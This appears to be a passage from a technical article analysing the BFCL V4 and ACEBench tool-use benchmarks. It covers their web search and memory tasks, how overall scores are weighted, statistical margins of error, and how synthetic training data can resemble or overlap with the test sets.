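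Real agents also have to cope with a changing web, so a frozen set of pages would be less realistic. But a search score depends on the model, the search service and the date, so comparisons are reliable only between models tested at about the same time with the same service.

### Search scores

The official leaderboard publishes scores by split, but it is out of date. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how long agents should reason before acting, cites the page as it stood on 3 October 2026. The page had last been updated on 12 April, so it can't include any model released since then. The scores below are for open models and come from *FunReason-MT Technical Report* (2025), which reproduces leaderboard figures, and from Wizwand's *Tool Use on BFCL Agentic v4 (out-of-distribution)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results. They are weak evidence of how the strongest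 models of late 2026 perform.

| Model | Date | Search with snippets | Search without snippets | Memory average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | February 2026 | 34% | – | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | February 2026 | 32% | – | 25.0% |
| xLAM-2-32b | February 2026 | 31% | – | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | February 2026 | 16% | – | 18.9% |
| xLAM-2-70b | February 2026 | 13% | – | 17.6% |
| xLAM-2-8b | February 2026 | 8% | – | 15.7% |
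| ToolACE-2-8B | August 2025 | 13% | 5% | 20.7% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | August 2025 | 7% | 1% | 8.6% |
| BitAgent-8B | August 2025 | 4% | 4% | 12.5% |
| xLAM-2-3b | August 2025 | 1% | 2% | 13.3% |

xLAM-2-70b led the June 2025 table for V3 but scores 13% on web search, below Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model a fifth of its size. Excellent scores on scripted tool use evidently don't guarantee even mediocre ones on open-ended search.

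ToolACE-2-8B and Watt-Tool-8B lost most of their few points when snippets were removed. The differences for the two weakest models are not meaningful, because each percentage point is a single question. In EvalScope's sample output, Alibaba's larger qwen-plus also did worse without snippets, answering 4 of 10 questions correctly instead of 7, though ten questions are too few to prove much.

Small models do badly on these tasks unless their developers train them further. Qwen3-4B scored 5% on web search in *FunReason-MT Technical Report*, and the 8-billion-parameter model that Hao and colleagues started from scored 3%. Both papers report gains from training on synthetic data.

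A score labeled "BFCL V4" may not include any of these tasks. *AgenticQwen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports "BFCL-V4 Multi-turn" results in its main table, but the four columns are the multi-turn splits that date from V3. The other V4 subsets are in an appendix.

### Three kinds of memory

The memory tasks have two phases. In the first, the model goes through a set of conversations and saves information to a store outside its context. In the second, it answers questions from that store. The first phase is hard because the model has to choose what to save before it sees the questions.

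BFCL runs the same 155 questions with three types of memory store. A user might mention that her flight to Oslo has moved from Tuesday to Thursday, and much later ask which day she flies.

The **key-value** store holds records, each under a label. If the model saves the change under `oslo_flight`, a later search for `travel_dates` could return nothing, so consistent, predictable labels help it find the record again.

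The **vector** memory uses a separate model to convert each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search returns the notes closest in meaning to the query, so the exact wording matters much less. But notes saying that a user flies on Tuesday and that she flies on Thursday are very close in meaning, so a model that added the new note without replacing the old one may get both back.

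**Recursive summary.** The model keeps one running text of up to 10,000 characters and rewrites it as the conversations go on. It doesn't have to remember labels or search for entries. However, each rewrite may drop details to make room, such as the flight.

In all three cases, a wrong answer could mean that the model never saved the fact, saved it but couldn't find it, or found it but misread it. The score doesn't distinguish between these failures, so a developer would have to inspect the store to find out which one occurred.

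### Memory scores

Most models do best with the running summary and worst with key-value records. The first four rows below come from Yan and colleagues, who ran Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, inside several kinds of agent software. The Qwen row comes from Wizwand's *Agentic memory on BFCL V4*, and the last four come from *FunReason-MT Technical Report*.

| Model and agent software | Date | Key-value | Vector | Recursive summary |
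|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, PORA | October 2026 | 77.4% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, PORA's agent with short reasoning only | October 2026 | 74.2% | 71.0% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, LATS | October 2026 | 44.5% | 49.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, Plan and Budget | October 2026 | 18.1% | 16.1% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | December 2025 | 11.0% | 16.1% | 41.9% |
| ToolACE-2-8B | August 2025 | 7.7% | 18.1% | 36.1% |
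| xLAM-2-3b | August 2025 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 24.5% |
| BitAgent-8B | August 2025 | 4.5% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | August 2025 | 3.9% | 13.6% | 8.4% |

The most likely reason for the pattern is that a summary needs no retrieval, so any fact it contains is already in the model's context. BitAgent-8B and Watt-Tool-8B are exceptions, and they may be poor at rewriting the summary. The recursive summary was also slower. Across Yan and colleagues' PORA runs, requests to the model took about 15,600 seconds in total with it, compared with 4,700 with key-value records and 3,100 with the vector store.

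More surprisingly, Gemma scores anywhere from 16% to 81% on vector memory, depending on the software around it. PORA is a small add-on that decides before each step whether the model should reason briefly or at length, but this decision explains only a little of the range. With the add-on off and the reasoning always short, the same agent still scores 71%. A lack of reasoning doesn't explain the weaker set-ups' scores either. When Yan and colleagues doubled the total reasoning allowance, PORA's vector score fell from 81.3% to 75.5%, a drop within the margin of error.

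Most of the difference must therefore come from the rest of the agent: how it takes notes and searches them, and how long it keeps trying. Step limits and reasoning budgets also varied between the methods, so the table isn't a fair ranking. It does show that a bare model's low memory score may be due more to the loop BFCL runs it in than to the model. Saeidi and colleagues' work on ACEBench's Agent tasks suggests the same.

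The memory scores are also less precise than 155 questions would suggest. The questions draw on five sets of conversations, with between 25 and 50 questions on each, so a model that takes poor notes on one set can lose dozens of answers. Yan and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole sets. PORA led the best outside method on key-value memory by 32.9 points, with a 95% interval of 17.6 to 46.4. With five sets, the smallest possible p-value in their exact test is 0.0625, so even a method that won on every set could not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

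In other ways, V4's memory tasks are more stable than its web search tasks. The facts come from conversations inside the benchmark, so a model can't know them from the news. The answers don't change over time, and no search company can affect the result. A memory score from 2025 is therefore easier to compare with one from 2026, as long as both models ran on the same agent software and neither trained on the questions.

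### The cue in the question

*DolphinBench* (2026), a newer test of agent memory, raises a different objection to most memory benchmarks. They typically give a system a long history and then ask questions about it. In real work, an agent booking a restaurant has to realise, unprompted, that something the user said months ago might matter. A benchmark that asks directly skips what *DolphinBench* considers the hardest step, "recognizing that retrieval is required at all".

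BFCL V4 is partly open to this criticism, because a model that receives a question knows there is something to find. But the model must choose what to write down without knowing the questions, which tests foresight that a system reading a finished history doesn't need.

*DolphinBench* tests memory with tasks instead of questions. It simulates years of conversation between a user and an agent, then sets tasks that the agent can do correctly only if it uses particular details from that history. The best agent completed 70.67% of them. Memory systems ranked differently depending on which agent used them, much as Gemma's memory scores changed with the software around it. A model's score with one of BFCL's three memory stores is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with a different memory system in a company's product.

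### The case for these tasks

Despite their faults, the search and memory tasks test things that the rest of BFCL can't. A search can reasonably use many different queries, so no list of accepted calls could cover them all. V4 grades only the final answer and accepts any way of reaching it, whereas V3's multi-turn checker rejects some valid ways. The model also has to plan, because it can't write the third query of the tea question until it has the result of the second. And it has to notice when a result is wrong or too old and try again.

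xLAM-2-70b's scores are good evidence that these abilities are distinct from making well-formed calls, which the model does very well. Someone choosing a model to research questions on the web would learn more from a V4 search score than from any number of AST results, provided the competing models ran under the same conditions.

Marking only the answer gives a model the same credit for a careful search, a lucky guess and a fact it already knew. The tasks are also low-risk, since searching changes nothing on the web and the memory tools change only the model's own notes. These splits don't penalise a model for acting without permission, because it has nothing to buy, send or delete on the user's behalf. Even the top score on both doesn't show that a model would avoid a mistake such as ordering the wrong shares.

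## How the overall scores are built and how precise they are

Each benchmark's overall score depends heavily on how much each kind of task counts. BFCL V4 gives 70% of its weight to multi-turn, search and memory tasks. ACEBench gives its Agent tasks about 15%.

### BFCL V4's formula

EvalScope gives the formula as

overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × Live + 0.1 × Non-Live + 0.1 × hallucination.

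"Agentic" means the web search and memory tasks, and "hallucination" means the irrelevance tasks. EvalScope's documentation includes a sample run of Alibaba's qwen-plus on ten items per split. That is too few to rate the model but enough to check the arithmetic:

0.4 × 0.3584 + 0.3 × 0.375 + 0.1 × (0.85 + 0.85 + 0.95) = 0.5209.

The same output shows how the splits combine within each part. The model scored 0.7 and 0.4 on the two versions of web search, an average of 0.55, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 with the three memory stores, an average of 0.167. The agentic score is the mean of those two averages, 0.358, rather than the plain mean of all five splits, 0.32. Web search and memory therefore each count for 20% of the total. The four multi-turn splits average to 0.375, so each counts for 7.5%.

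The Live part seems to work differently, pooling items instead of averaging the splits. LLM Reference's *BFCL* page (2026), on a site that collects benchmark results, copies the component scores of twelve models from the official board. Each Live score equals a whole number of items out of 1,351, the combined size of the four Live splits where a correct call exists. If the items are pooled, the 16 Live parallel items hardly affect the result.

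Individual items have very different weights under these rules. A correct answer to one web search question adds 0.1 points to the overall score, as much as 48 correct answers on the simple Python split. A faulty answer key for a search question can lower a model's overall score by 0.2 points, because the question appears in both versions.

BFCL leaves the relevance split out of the total, so a model that never called a function would get full marks for hallucination and an overall score of at least 10. The lowest V4 score that LLM Reference lists is below that, at 7.2.

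### The same models under V3 and V4

In the leaderboard figures that Hao and colleagues reproduce, each V3 total is the plain mean of the Non-Live, Live and multi-turn scores. The share of the total that comes from single-turn calls fell from two-thirds in V3 to a fifth in V4, or three-tenths if the irrelevance tasks are counted. The table takes its V3 totals from Hao and colleagues and its V4 figures from LLM Reference.

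| Model | Multi-turn | Web search | Memory | V3 total | V4 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 68.0% | 77.5% | 55.7% | 78.82% | 72.38% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 58.9% | 82.5% | 54.0% | 75.20% | 69.57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.9% | 21.5% | 26.7% | 72.88% | 48.71% |
| Kimi K2 | 50.6% | 66.5% | 29.0% | 70.30% | 59.06% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 75.5% | 45.8% | 60.12% | 55.87% |

Grok 4.1 Fast's overall score drops 5.6 points from V3 to V4. Its Non-Live, Live and multi-turn scores are the same in both sources, apart from rounding, so the whole drop comes from the new tasks and weights. The new version also changes how models rank. Qwen3-32B leads GPT-5.2 by almost 13 points on V3 and trails it by 7 on V4.

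Web search accounts for most of the difference in the five models' V4 totals. A component's effect on the ranking depends on its weight and on how far apart the models score on it. The five models' web search scores span 61 points, which makes a difference of 12 points in the total. Their Non-Live scores span 7 points, which makes a difference of less than one. Two models can therefore have similar V4 totals even if one is strong at web search and weak elsewhere and the other is the reverse. For choosing a model for booking or trading, with no open-ended research, the multi-turn score is a better guide than the total.

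The V4 score for Grok in the table comes from an aggregator, but its six component scores do combine to 69.57. xAI's announcement, *Grok 4.1 Fast and Agent Tools API* (2025), gives 72%, but it doesn't include the component scores needed to recompute that number or explain the 2.4-point gap. Variation between runs of the model, changes to the web, or different settings could account for the gap.

### ACEBench's square-root weights

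Chen and colleagues weight each of their three types by the square root of its number of items:

weight of a type = √n ÷ (√n_Normal + √n_Special + √n_Agent).

With 823 Normal, 150 Special and 50 Agent items, the weights come to about 0.60, 0.26 and 0.15. These weights don't quite reproduce the published totals. On Chen and colleagues' code page, Watt-Tool-8B scores 0.763 on Normal, 0.100 on Special and 0.040 on Agent items. Its overall score is listed as 0.474, but the weights give 0.487.

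A version of the test documented by EvalScope uses 0.578, 0.2676 and 0.1545, which do give 0.474. They fit a Normal type with 700 items instead of 823. The likely explanation is that the 223 multi-turn entries are steps in about 100 dialogues. EvalScope notes that a dialogue counts as correct only if every step is, so each dialogue is one item. For GPT-4o, the result is

0.578 × 0.88 + 0.2676 × 0.93 + 0.1545 × 0.64 = 0.86,

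which matches the paper.

The square root is a compromise between counting every item equally and counting every type equally. Equal weight per item would give the Agent type under 6% of the score, while equal weight per type would give it a third, so each of its 50 tasks would have a very large effect.

Items within the Normal type count equally, and 300 of the 700 are Atom items, so Atom items make up about a quarter of the overall ACEBench score, more than all the Agent tasks combined. A model could raise its total by about 5 points by scoring 20 points higher on Atom items, which test filling in numbers, lists and menus, without completing any more Agent tasks.

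ACEBench rewards abstention much more than BFCL does. Its Special type carries 27% of the weight, while BFCL's irrelevance tasks carry 10%, and BFCL's withheld multi-turn splits don't score the turn on which the model should abstain. This is why Watt-Tool-8B scores below 50% overall on ACEBench despite scoring 76% on Normal items.

### How precise a score is

A score on a split estimates how often the model would succeed on tasks of that kind, and the estimate is rough when the split is small. If the tasks are independent, the 95% margin of error is about

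1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. The margin is widest at p = 50%. The item counts below come from EvalScope's copies of the two benchmarks.

| Part of the benchmark | Tasks | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ACEBench Agent, multi-step | 20 | ±22 points |
| ACEBench Agent, multi-turn | 30 | ±18 |
| ACEBench Agent, all | 50 | ±14 |
| BFCL web search, one version | 100 | ±10 |
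| BFCL memory, one store | 155 | ±8 |
| BFCL multi-turn, one split | 200 | ±7 |
| BFCL Live, pooled | 1,351 | ±3 |

A model that completes 25 of ACEBench's 50 Agent tasks could have a true success rate anywhere between 36% and 64%. In Chen and colleagues' English results, GPT-4-Turbo scores 62% on the Agent type and GPT-4o scores 56%. That gap is about three tasks, which is almost no evidence of which model is the better agent. The results do support the claim that both are far ahead of Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 15%.

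The difference between two models' scores is less precise than either score, because both are uncertain. For two independent scores near 50%, the margin on the difference is about ±20 points with 50 tasks and ±10 with 200. Models are usually tested on the same tasks, which narrows the margin because an easy task is easy for both, but this doesn't help much with very few tasks. When Saeidi and colleagues switched Qwen3-32B to ReAct, the number of tasks it completed fell from 7 to 4 out of 30. In the case most favourable to a real difference, the 4 were all among the original 7, so only three results changed, all in the same direction. Even if ReAct had no effect, three changed results would all go the same way a quarter of the time, as with three coin tosses.

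Overall scores are steadier because they combine many items. The margin on Grok 4.1 Fast's V4 score of 69.57 would be about ±1.8 points if every item were independent, but BFCL uses each search question twice, each memory question three times and each base conversation four times. Counting each of these only once widens the margin to about ±3. The true margin is probably between the two, or slightly wider than ±3 because the memory questions draw on only five sets of conversations. GLM-4.6's 2.8-point lead over Grok is therefore at most weak evidence that it is better, while its 24-point lead over Qwen3-32B is far too large to be chance.

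GPT-4o's overall score on the English version of ACEBench has a margin of error of about ±3 points. Its lead over GPT-4-Turbo, 82% to 80%, is smaller than that, so the order of the top two is unsettled. More than half of the variance in GPT-4o's score comes from the Agent tasks, which carry only 15% of the weight.

These margins account only for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes and how the model responds. They don't account for errors in the answer keys, and they apply only to tasks like those in the test.

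### Scores that don't compare

The official BFCL board was still the version from April when LLM Reference retrieved it on 26 October 2026. Anyone who wants a V4 score for a newer model has to rely on its developer or a third party, and their settings differ:

- Sarvam, an AI developer, allowed its 105-billion-parameter model up to 20 steps per user turn and left out three Live items.
- InclusionAI ran LLaDA2.2-flash inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.
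- Aleph Alpha reports 61.4 for one release of its Kolibri-1 model and 60.4 for another release that stores the model's numbers at higher precision.

The three missing Live items are worth about 0.02 points in total, too little to matter. The choice of agent software could matter a lot, since Gemma's memory scores changed so much with it. LLM Reference doesn't list who ran the test or what software they used for its three highest V4 entries.

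A single paper can report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. In Hao and colleagues' main table, Qwen3-4B rises from 62.13% to 79.14% on V3 after reinforcement learning on their data, but in their discussion of model size it rises from 60.21% to 77.14%. The gains are almost identical, but the starting scores differ by nearly 2 points, and Hao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

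Incomplete runs are a bigger problem. According to Gorilla's instructions, BFCL's software counts any category the evaluator didn't run as 0 in the summary scores. If someone without a search key ran Grok 4.1 Fast on everything except the search tasks, its total would fall from 69.57 to 53.07. EvalScope's ACEBench test instead rescales the weights of the remaining categories. If an evaluator skipped the Agent tasks, DeepSeek-Chat's combined score would rise from 75% to about 83%, because those are its weakest.

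Some papers also report results on part of a benchmark under the name of the whole. Hao and colleagues give ACEBench results only for the single-turn and multi-turn categories. These hold about 300 of the 900 items and include none of the Special or Agent tasks. On the single-turn items, their two models score 81.5% and 80.5% against GPT-4o's 78.0%, a lead they call substantial. The larger lead is 7 of 200 items, well within the margin of error.

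ACEBench's overall scores also differ between its English and Chinese versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 62% in English, 76% in Chinese and 69% combined, and any of these could correctly be reported as its ACEBench score.

The evaluation toolkit can affect a score as much as the language does. EvalScope has documented two versions of its ACEBench test. The first scores Agent tasks on the final state, and gives zero on the multi-turn ones if the evaluator hasn't set up a simulated user. The second falls back on process accuracy, which is usually much higher, when a model doesn't return a final state. The first version also corrects an item about a solar eclipse over Athens by adding the missing date, 1 January 2023, which makes the expected answer right.

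## Training data that resembles the test

A margin of error accounts for luck in which tasks a benchmark includes, but not for training on similar tasks. Developers train most small tool-using models on synthetic data written by language models, and much of this data resembles BFCL or ACEBench. The resemblance affects what a score means, and it ranges from sharing a kind of request to sharing an answer key.

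### Why developers use synthetic data

Logs of real people using tools through language models would be the natural training material. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these logs are scarce, hard to access and full of private information, and that most of them record calls that worked. A model trained only on logs would therefore see few unclear requests, missing tools or failed calls. Paying people to write examples is expensive because each one needs a request, a set of schemas and a correct call.

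A language model can write thousands of training examples for any function that has a schema, and a program can catch many of the mistakes. *APIGen* (2024), an early pipeline of this kind, used its data to train models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, then tested them on BFCL about four months after the leaderboard launched. People have therefore been using BFCL to judge synthetic data for nearly as long as the leaderboard has existed.

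### A typical pipeline

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *GenesisFunc*, describe a pipeline from the Chinese technology company Alibaba that has most of the usual steps.

1. The developers gather a pool of functions, in this case 1,000. GPT-4o groups similar ones so that the developers can drop near-duplicates, and people briefly check the rest.
2. For each dialogue, a language model picks the functions that the request will need and adds distractors, which are other functions that it won't.
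3. Two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write the dialogue. One plays the user. The other plays the assistant, which can make a call, ask a question or answer in words. Another copy keeps track of the themes so far, to prevent repetition, and one more picks the best of four drafts.
4. A program checks the format, the parameters and the structure of the dialogue. GPT-4o then rates whether the calls are faithful to the request and complete the task.
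5. People review the roughly 5% of dialogues that fail these checks, which took about 15 hours in total.
6. The developers train a model on the result, here Qwen3-8B.

More than 80% of the errors that the automatic checks missed were in argument values, not in the choice of function. Argument values were also the most common source of model errors on ACEBench's Normal items, so the models that generate the training data have the same weakness as the models trained on it.

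The two main forms of training are supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model correct answers to imitate, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. Reinforcement learning requires a reference answer or a simulated service to judge those attempts. Xu, Deng and colleagues raised a model's ACEBench multi-turn score from 65% to 70% by using supervised fine-tuning on the single-turn and special cases, then reinforcement learning on the multi-turn dialogues.

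Some pipelines, such as the one described in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, choose the function and its argument values first and then write a request to fit, because the request and the call agree better that way. The same paper points out that, without guidance, language models generating synthetic data keep choosing the same few values. In ToolACE, a widely used synthetic training set, most of the currencies are US dollars, and a stock-market function will probably get Apple's symbol again and again. Some of BFCL's trading conversations are also about Apple shares, so a model can look competent on them without having learned to handle a less familiar company.

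### Training on half of the benchmark

BFCL V3 has no official training set, as *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) notes, so anyone who wants to train on its multi-turn tasks has to divide up the test. Lu, Wang and colleagues did this for their method, Environment Tuning, in *Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment* (2025, published at ICLR 2026). They trained on 100 tasks from each of the four multi-turn splits and tested on the other 400.

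The model gets no example answers. It attempts the conversations and earns

reward = turns that pass ÷ all turns.

A turn passes if it meets BFCL's usual conditions on state and results. A conversation in which three of four turns pass gets a reward of 0.75 in training, though BFCL would score it 0. When training used an all-or-nothing reward instead, scores on the missing-parameter and missing-function splits stayed close to zero.

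Training has four stages. The model first learns to write well-formed calls. It then practises base conversations, moves on to all four splits, and finally repeats all four without extra help. The help in the two middle stages is clearer error messages. For example, when a model tries to book a flight with an invalid airport code, BFCL's travel service reports only that no route is available, while the training version reports that the code is invalid.

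| Starting model | BFCL multi-turn (test half) | BFCL web search | BFCL memory | ACEBench Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0% → 36.9% | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.5% → 28.3% | 1.0% → 15.0% | 15.9% → 18.1% | 1.7% → 4.2% |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 38.0% → 47.2% | 9.0% → 14.0% | 22.8% → 19.6% | 8.3% → 15.0% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 35.7% → 54.3% | 4.0% → 8.0% | 13.3% → 19.4% | 2.5% → 7.5% |

Scores on the test half of BFCL V3 rose by 9 to 30 points. On the three tests that share no tasks with the training data, the changes range from a 3-point loss to a 14-point gain, and most are 7 points or less. The largest ACEBench gain equals about three of the 50 Agent tasks. Some of the improvement from training carries over to other tests, especially web search, but the score on the test half overstates how much.

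Part of the reason is that the model learns the quirks of BFCL's simulated services. On a real computer, the `rm` command can delete a file by its full path. In BFCL's file system, the command takes only a name, which the model can learn from the error message during training. Knowing this helps only in test conversations that involve deleting a file.

### Related conversations on both sides

The test half is also not fully separate from the training half, because the harder splits are altered copies of the base conversations. A diagram by Lu and colleagues, adapted from BFCL's V3 announcement, shows the base, missing-parameter and missing-function versions starting from the same user request. A conversation about filing a report therefore exists four times, with much the same files and reference calls.

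Lu and colleagues don't say whether they chose the same 100 conversations in every split. If they did, for example by taking the first 100 of each file, all four versions of a conversation are on the same side and there is no leak. If they drew 100 at random from each split separately, the chance that a test task has at least one relative in the training half is

1 − (½)³ = 87.5%,

or about 350 of the 400 test tasks. The model would then meet conversations in the test that it had already practised, with feedback, in a slightly different form. Scoring the test tasks with and without relatives separately would show how much this matters.

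Two smaller details are also unclear. The second training stage uses "the full Base split", which taken literally would include the test half's base conversations, but the stated total of 400 training tasks suggests otherwise. Lu and colleagues also use 100 validation tasks from "the remaining BFCL data" to decide when to move to the next stage. If these are multi-turn tasks, they must come from the test half, so test tasks would influence the training even though the model doesn't train on them.

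*SEAL* removes the validation problem by re-running Environment Tuning with a separate development set. The method scored 37.0% on 400 V3 test tasks, so its gain doesn't depend on having used the test during development. But plain reinforcement learning scored 30.8% in the same comparison, compared with 17.4% in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Environment Tuning's advantage over plain reinforcement learning may therefore be closer to 6 points than to 20, though each *SEAL* result comes from a single training run.

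Splitting the data by subject would keep versions of the same conversation on the same side of the split. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) trains on BFCL's file-system and car conversations and tests on trading and travel. Every version of a trading conversation uses the trading account, so none of them can end up in training. Another advantage is that the test uses tools the model hasn't trained with.

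Other papers do train on BFCL's own tasks. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* trains on randomly chosen base conversations, so a test on the harder splits would include altered copies of them. *RC-GRPO* (2026) fine-tunes on the reference solutions to all 800 multi-turn tasks, taken from BFCL's answer files, as expert examples. A model trained this way needs a different test, because it could score well on those tasks by recall alone.

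### The same tools

GenesisFunc resembles BFCL less closely because its requests are new, though all 1,000 functions in its pool come from BFCL's evaluation set. Xu, Deng and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and call BFCL their "in-domain" test. *ToolLoop* also takes some of its functions from BFCL.

Training on data about a benchmark's functions could teach a model what a parameter usually contains, or which of two similar functions fits a request, even though the model always sees the schemas during the test. An experiment by Xu, Deng and colleagues helps to measure this advantage. They trained one model on data about BFCL's functions and another on data about both BFCL's and ACEBench's functions. Neither set included the functions in API-Bank, an older tool-use benchmark.

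| Test | Qwen3-8B before training | Trained on BFCL's functions | ACEBench's functions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | 83.2% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| API-Bank | 55.6% | 64.8% | 65.1% |
| ACEBench, Normal and Special | 70.8% | 78.6% | 81.9% |

Training on BFCL's functions removed 32% of the model's errors on BFCL, 27% on ACEBench and 21% on API-Bank, so familiarity with the tools may have helped a little. The BFCL score rose by 5.4 points, less than the other two, but it started much higher, so comparing point gains overstates how well the method generalizes.

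The last column is better evidence. Adding ACEBench's functions to the training data raised the ACEBench score by another 3.2 points and left the other two almost unchanged. If the extra data had made the model better at calling functions in general, all three scores should have risen. So 3.2 points is a reasonable estimate of the gain from training on the test's own functions, compared with 7.8 points from training on other functions. The estimate holds only for single calls and short dialogues, because none of these tests includes BFCL's stateful conversations or ACEBench's Agent tasks, where knowing how a service behaves probably matters much more.

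### The same way of making the data

A test and a training set can be made the same way even if they share no functions or requests, as with ACEBench and ToolACE. ACEBench's published version has eleven authors, seven of whom also worked on ToolACE. The public version of ToolACE has about 20,000 examples.

Chen and colleagues created ACEBench's functions with ToolACE's "self-evolution" method. A language model builds a tree of domains and features from the documentation of real APIs, then keeps extending the tree and writing new functions to fill it. Each test item gets a few of these functions. For simple items, a model writes the request from a template. For more complicated ones, several models play the user, the assistant and the tools.

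Chen and colleagues also took some of their quality checks from ToolACE, adapting its rules for judging whether a function's definition is clear, whether a call could run and whether the dialogue is accurate. People then reviewed only the items that three strong models had flagged, about a fifth of the total. This favours requests that language models find natural, which are also the kind that other language models write for training sets.

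Comparing ToolACE-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the model it was fine-tuned from, is a rough check on whether training on ToolACE data gives a model an advantage on ACEBench. Xu, Deng and colleagues tested both models on both benchmarks. The fine-tuning removed about 45% of Llama's errors on ACEBench's Normal items (the score rose from 46.3% to 70.3%) and about 50% of its errors on BFCL's single-turn tasks (72.0% to 85.9%). If the recipe shared by ToolACE and ACEBench had made ACEBench easier for the fine-tuned model, the improvement on ACEBench should have been clearly larger than on BFCL. On ACEBench's Special items, the score fell from 46.6% to 1.0%, in line with the other tool-tuned models.

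This comparison covers only one model and can't detect an advantage shared by every model trained on synthetic data. If ACEBench's Normal items are easier for all of them than real users' requests, ToolACE-8B won't stand out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their generated data differs from real data, which raises the same concern.

### The same kinds of failure

Few natural examples show a model declining to call a function, so developers create them. The pipeline in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* generates a complete call, then leaves a required detail out of the request. For example, "Book a flight leaving Paris tomorrow" has no destination. ACEBench includes a nearly identical request for a flight to Beijing.

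GenesisFunc includes dialogues with unsuitable functions and invalid values, the faults behind ACEBench's "Exceed" and "Error" items. Xu, Deng and colleagues call ACEBench "out-of-domain" because its functions were not in their original pool. That label is fair for the tools, but their model had trained on these kinds of fault, and its Special score rose from 76.7% to 83.7%.

Leaving such examples out has the opposite effect. Every request in the training data for *LegoEnv* (2026) asks for at least one change to a system, so the model is never rewarded for declining. After supervised training on this data, two models' irrelevance scores fell by five to eight points. A good irrelevance or Special score may therefore reflect training on similar refusals, and it is weaker evidence that the model will recognise other reasons to decline, such as a request that is complete but would do harm.

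### New tools, familiar problems

Xu, Li and colleagues designed their pipeline, COVERT, so that its tools differ from those of BFCL V3 and ACEBench in schema and domain. COVERT begins with simple examples that have one tool, one clear request and a known correct call, such as looking up Tesla's share price. It then makes them harder without changing the correct call, for example by referring to the company indirectly, adding similar but unhelpful tools, or putting the price inside a long system log.

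The right response does change in some examples. The tool may return a connection error, which the model should report instead of inventing a price. The request may also lack a required detail or have nothing to do with the tools. Reinforcement learning uses the known call as the reference for most examples, and a small language model judges the rest.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
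| BFCL V3, overall | 54.1% → 57.2% | 56.5% → 59.9% |
| BFCL V3, irrelevance | 67.9% → 80.1% | 69.3% → 81.2% |
| BFCL V3, multi-turn | 10.0% → 8.8% | 15.6% → 14.9% |
| ACEBench, overall | 42.6% → 51.2% | 53.0% → 59.3% |
| ACEBench, Special | 36.5% → 50.7% | 68.6% → 70.4% |
| ACEBench, Agent | 10.2% → 9.2% | 14.0% → 13.0% |

The overall gains are good evidence that a model can improve on a benchmark without training on its tools, but they are much less encouraging about agent work. Both models improved by about 12 points on irrelevance, which the training covered, but neither improved on the long stateful tasks, which were not covered. Xu, Li and colleagues expected no gain on the stateful tasks because their simulated tools don't keep track of changes over many turns.

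The gain on ACEBench's Special items probably comes from practice with incomplete and irrelevant requests, not from practice with noisy and faulty tool outputs, as the paper suggests. A Special item is a single faulty request and involves no tool output.

The training data also resembles the test in a way unrelated to tools, because Xu, Li and colleagues use the same short system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) in both. They argue that this rules out adaptation to the prompt as the source of the gains. But the shared prompt could just as well be a source of them, since their models trained with the prompt used in the test. They compare COVERT with fine-tuning on 1.5 million other synthetic examples, which cut the 14B model's Special score from 68.6% to 27.3%, and they suspect that the prompt's format caused the drop. If an unfamiliar prompt can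 lower a score by 41 points, training with the test prompt gives a model an advantage.

### Three training sets, one test

*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* compares training sets by fine-tuning the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, on three synthetic sets of equal size, using a sample of ToolACE, a sample of APIGen, and a new set of 1,793 examples designed to be more varied. For the new set, a language model writes several candidate requests, a program scores each by how much variety it would add, and the highest-scoring ones go into the set. The paper then tests all the models on BFCL's curated Python tasks.

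| BFCL tasks | No tuning | ToolACE | APIGen | More varied set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 50.0% | 78.3% | 61.5% | 82.0% |
| Multiple | 53.0% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 91.0% |
| Parallel | 48.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% | 82.0% |
| Parallel-multiple | 34.5% | 55.0% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Irrelevance | 1.3% | 95.4% | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| All | 38.3% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 85.2% |

The first column seems to understate what the model could do before tuning. The untuned model called a function on nearly every irrelevance task, and learning to stop accounts for between 38% and 48% of each tuned model's gain. Its other scores also look too low. Xu, Deng and colleagues got 95.0% from the same untuned model on the "multiple" tasks, compared with 53.0% in this column. The prompt or the required output format probably explains the difference. If so, much of the rise from 38.3% comes from learning to answer in the expected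 form.

The differences between the three tuned models are more trustworthy because all three were tested under the same conditions. The model tuned on the varied set scores 7.4 points higher than the one tuned on ToolACE and 8.1 points higher than the one tuned on APIGen, though the APIGen model is ahead on two of the five rows. BFCL's own requests are less varied than the varied set by most of the measures used, so the best-performing training set isn't simply the one most like the test.

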